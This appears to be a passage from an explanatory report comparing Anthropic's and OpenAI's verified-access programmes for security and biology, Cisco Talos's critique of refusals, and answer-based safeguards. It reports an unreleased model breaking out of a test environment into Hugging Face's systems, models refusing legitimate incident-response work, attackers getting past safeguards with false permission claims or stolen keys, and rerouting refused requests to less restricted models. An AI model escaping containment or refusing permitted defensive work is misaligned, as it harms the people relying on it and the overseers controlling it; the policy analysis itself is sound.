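An individual needs a paid plan and a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic relies on the team's word for this and doesn't examine every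 test. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

Approved organizations must also protect their accounts, because a thief who took over a verified account would get its looser safeguards. They must replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. This should make stolen keys much less useful. The programme also requires Anthropic to retain users' data, except for organizations that already have an exemption.

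Honest, skilled testers may still be turned down because of their government or clients. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers the laws an organization operates under and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Independent testers can't get Red Team Access, since individuals qualify only for the lowest level.

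Biologists have a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled only the first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organizations, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, but the two verification programs are still the only way to get access. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't relax the biology safeguards.

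OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it started with automated identity checks and later added levels for people who could show they worked in cyber defence. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* dates the expansion to 14 April. Individuals could apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff. The most permissive level went first to vetted security firms, organizations and researchers.

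SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those at the highest levels could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had adapted for defensive work and which refused fewer security tasks. This group is larger than Anthropic's first set of partners, but its size is no evidence that the checks keep attackers out. OpenAI also warned that it might restrict some uses for customers whose data it doesn't retain, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

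OpenAI gives biologists fewer options if they work alone. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organizations, which must prove the applicant's identity and affiliation and describe research that fits the institution's mission. They must also put someone in charge of insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Approval covers OpenAI's mainstream models. GPT-Rosalind, its specialist biology model, has a separate process, and Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that only selected business customers could use it.

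Developers have a practical reason to ask for an institutional affiliation, because an institution can supervise and discipline its staff, and can lose its access if they misuse it. But this favours large, established employers. The schemes also do little for people who probe a model to learn about its safeguards, because both companies designed them mainly for people who want to use a model in security or biology.

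### What refusals cost defenders

Cisco Talos, the security group that studied the hackers' logs, has also complained that models refuse too much. *The safety penalty*, which Talos published in August 2026, uses its title as a name for the delay and extra work that safeguards cause when they block legitimate security tasks. If a model refuses to unscramble malicious code, for example, an analyst has to do it by hand while the attacker is still in the network.

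Its main example is from July, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but it refused. The company then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but lost time.

Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it could switch faster than most organizations could have. Cisco Talos therefore recommends preparing an alternative before an emergency. A company can run its own model, rent servers for a model of its choice, or install software that detects a refusal and sends the request to a less restricted model. Cisco Talos also suggests that an industry's members could pay for a shared model and set its rules together, though they would all want to use it at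 once during a large attack.

A follow-up, Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, considers how refusals can hinder automated investigations. A defender needs to notice an intruder only once, so an intruder has to avoid notice at every step. If a refusal stalls the software that watches for intruders, the intruder gains time, and the author adds that attackers might cause such delays on purpose. The author proposes letting each security team set its own limits and lift particular ones with authorization.

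The Hugging Face case is good evidence that the penalty exists, but one incident can't show how common such delays are or how long they usually last. Cisco Talos doesn't measure how long this delay lasted, and it first advises companies to start counting refusals.

The same group also found models accepting a criminal's unsupported claim to have permission. Both complaints can be true, as the base-rate example shows, because a filter can miss some attackers while most of its refusals still go to legitimate users. The analyst at Hugging Face and a hacker with a cover story may also have encountered different safeguards.

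Those who favour strict rules reply that a looser rule for everyone helps attackers more than defenders. An amateur criminal may have only the model, while a security team also has colleagues, other tools and, increasingly, a verified account. For this reason, Anthropic bans some tasks that defenders also perform. The Yemeni group would presumably have worked faster if Claude had never refused it.

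Cisco Talos answers that attackers don't need a Claude with looser safeguards, because they can use open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which it says have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If those models are good enough for attackers, they are probably good enough for most defenders too, and the safeguards mainly burden defenders by making them set one up in advance. If they aren't good enough, safeguards on the best commercial models are still holding some attackers back, as the market for stolen Claude keys suggests. The asymmetry Talos describes is then only one of timing, since attackers can choose a model at leisure, while a defender may first run into the safeguards in the middle of a break-in.

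Developers can also relax the rules for the tasks that help defenders most. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, but requests to write exploits still go to a weaker model. Anthropic said people using it for programming could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards than before. Part of that reduction came from permitting more tasks, so it doesn't mean the classifier had become 60% better at recognizing attackers.

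Verified access would have suited Hugging Face better than a looser rule for everyone, since Defense Access covers the kind of investigation it was conducting. But two days is a long wait during a break-in, so a company has to apply before it needs access. Anthropic also warns approved users that the safeguards will still block some permitted work.

### Judging the answer instead of the person

A developer could avoid much of this by considering only how dangerous an answer would be, whatever the user's intent. That would require no passports or selfies, treat everyone alike and work just as well against someone with a stolen account. Fable's biology safeguards come close to this by sending questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, whoever asks. Isak and Dressman's monitor takes the same approach by ignoring stated purposes.

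This works well when hardly anyone has a good use for the answer, as with instructions for making a nerve agent, but badly when the answer is both dangerous and valuable. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, which is a serious loss if the model is as good at biology as the company says. The danger of an answer can also depend on who receives it, as with a script that tests a repair by attempting an attack.

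A developer who looked only at answers would also miss harm that people build from harmless answers. Anthropic's report describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find foreign suppliers and write emails asking them for prices, probably on behalf of the Russian government and defence industry. Each email was an ordinary business letter that concealed the real buyer, so a classifier that judged the emails alone would have had little basis for flagging them. The same person had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

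How dangerous an answer would be is a better guide to how much proof a developer should demand. Anthropic's levels already work roughly this way. Anyone can have their own code reviewed, malware analysis requires a passport or a business check, and writing exploits requires a professional record. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are prohibited at every level. Requests that state malicious intent are also prohibited, although attackers can avoid this rule by not stating their intent.

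Even a long investigation may not reveal what somebody intended. In the same report, Anthropic described scientists who had used Claude for potentially dangerous biology. One had used an automatically generated account and connected through US servers from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Another request, in May, was for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus.

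The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic didn't name the scientists or their institutions, partly because it was unsure of their aims. It still banned their accounts. The scientists had bypassed its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, which Anthropic could establish without knowing whether they wanted a weapon or a treatment.
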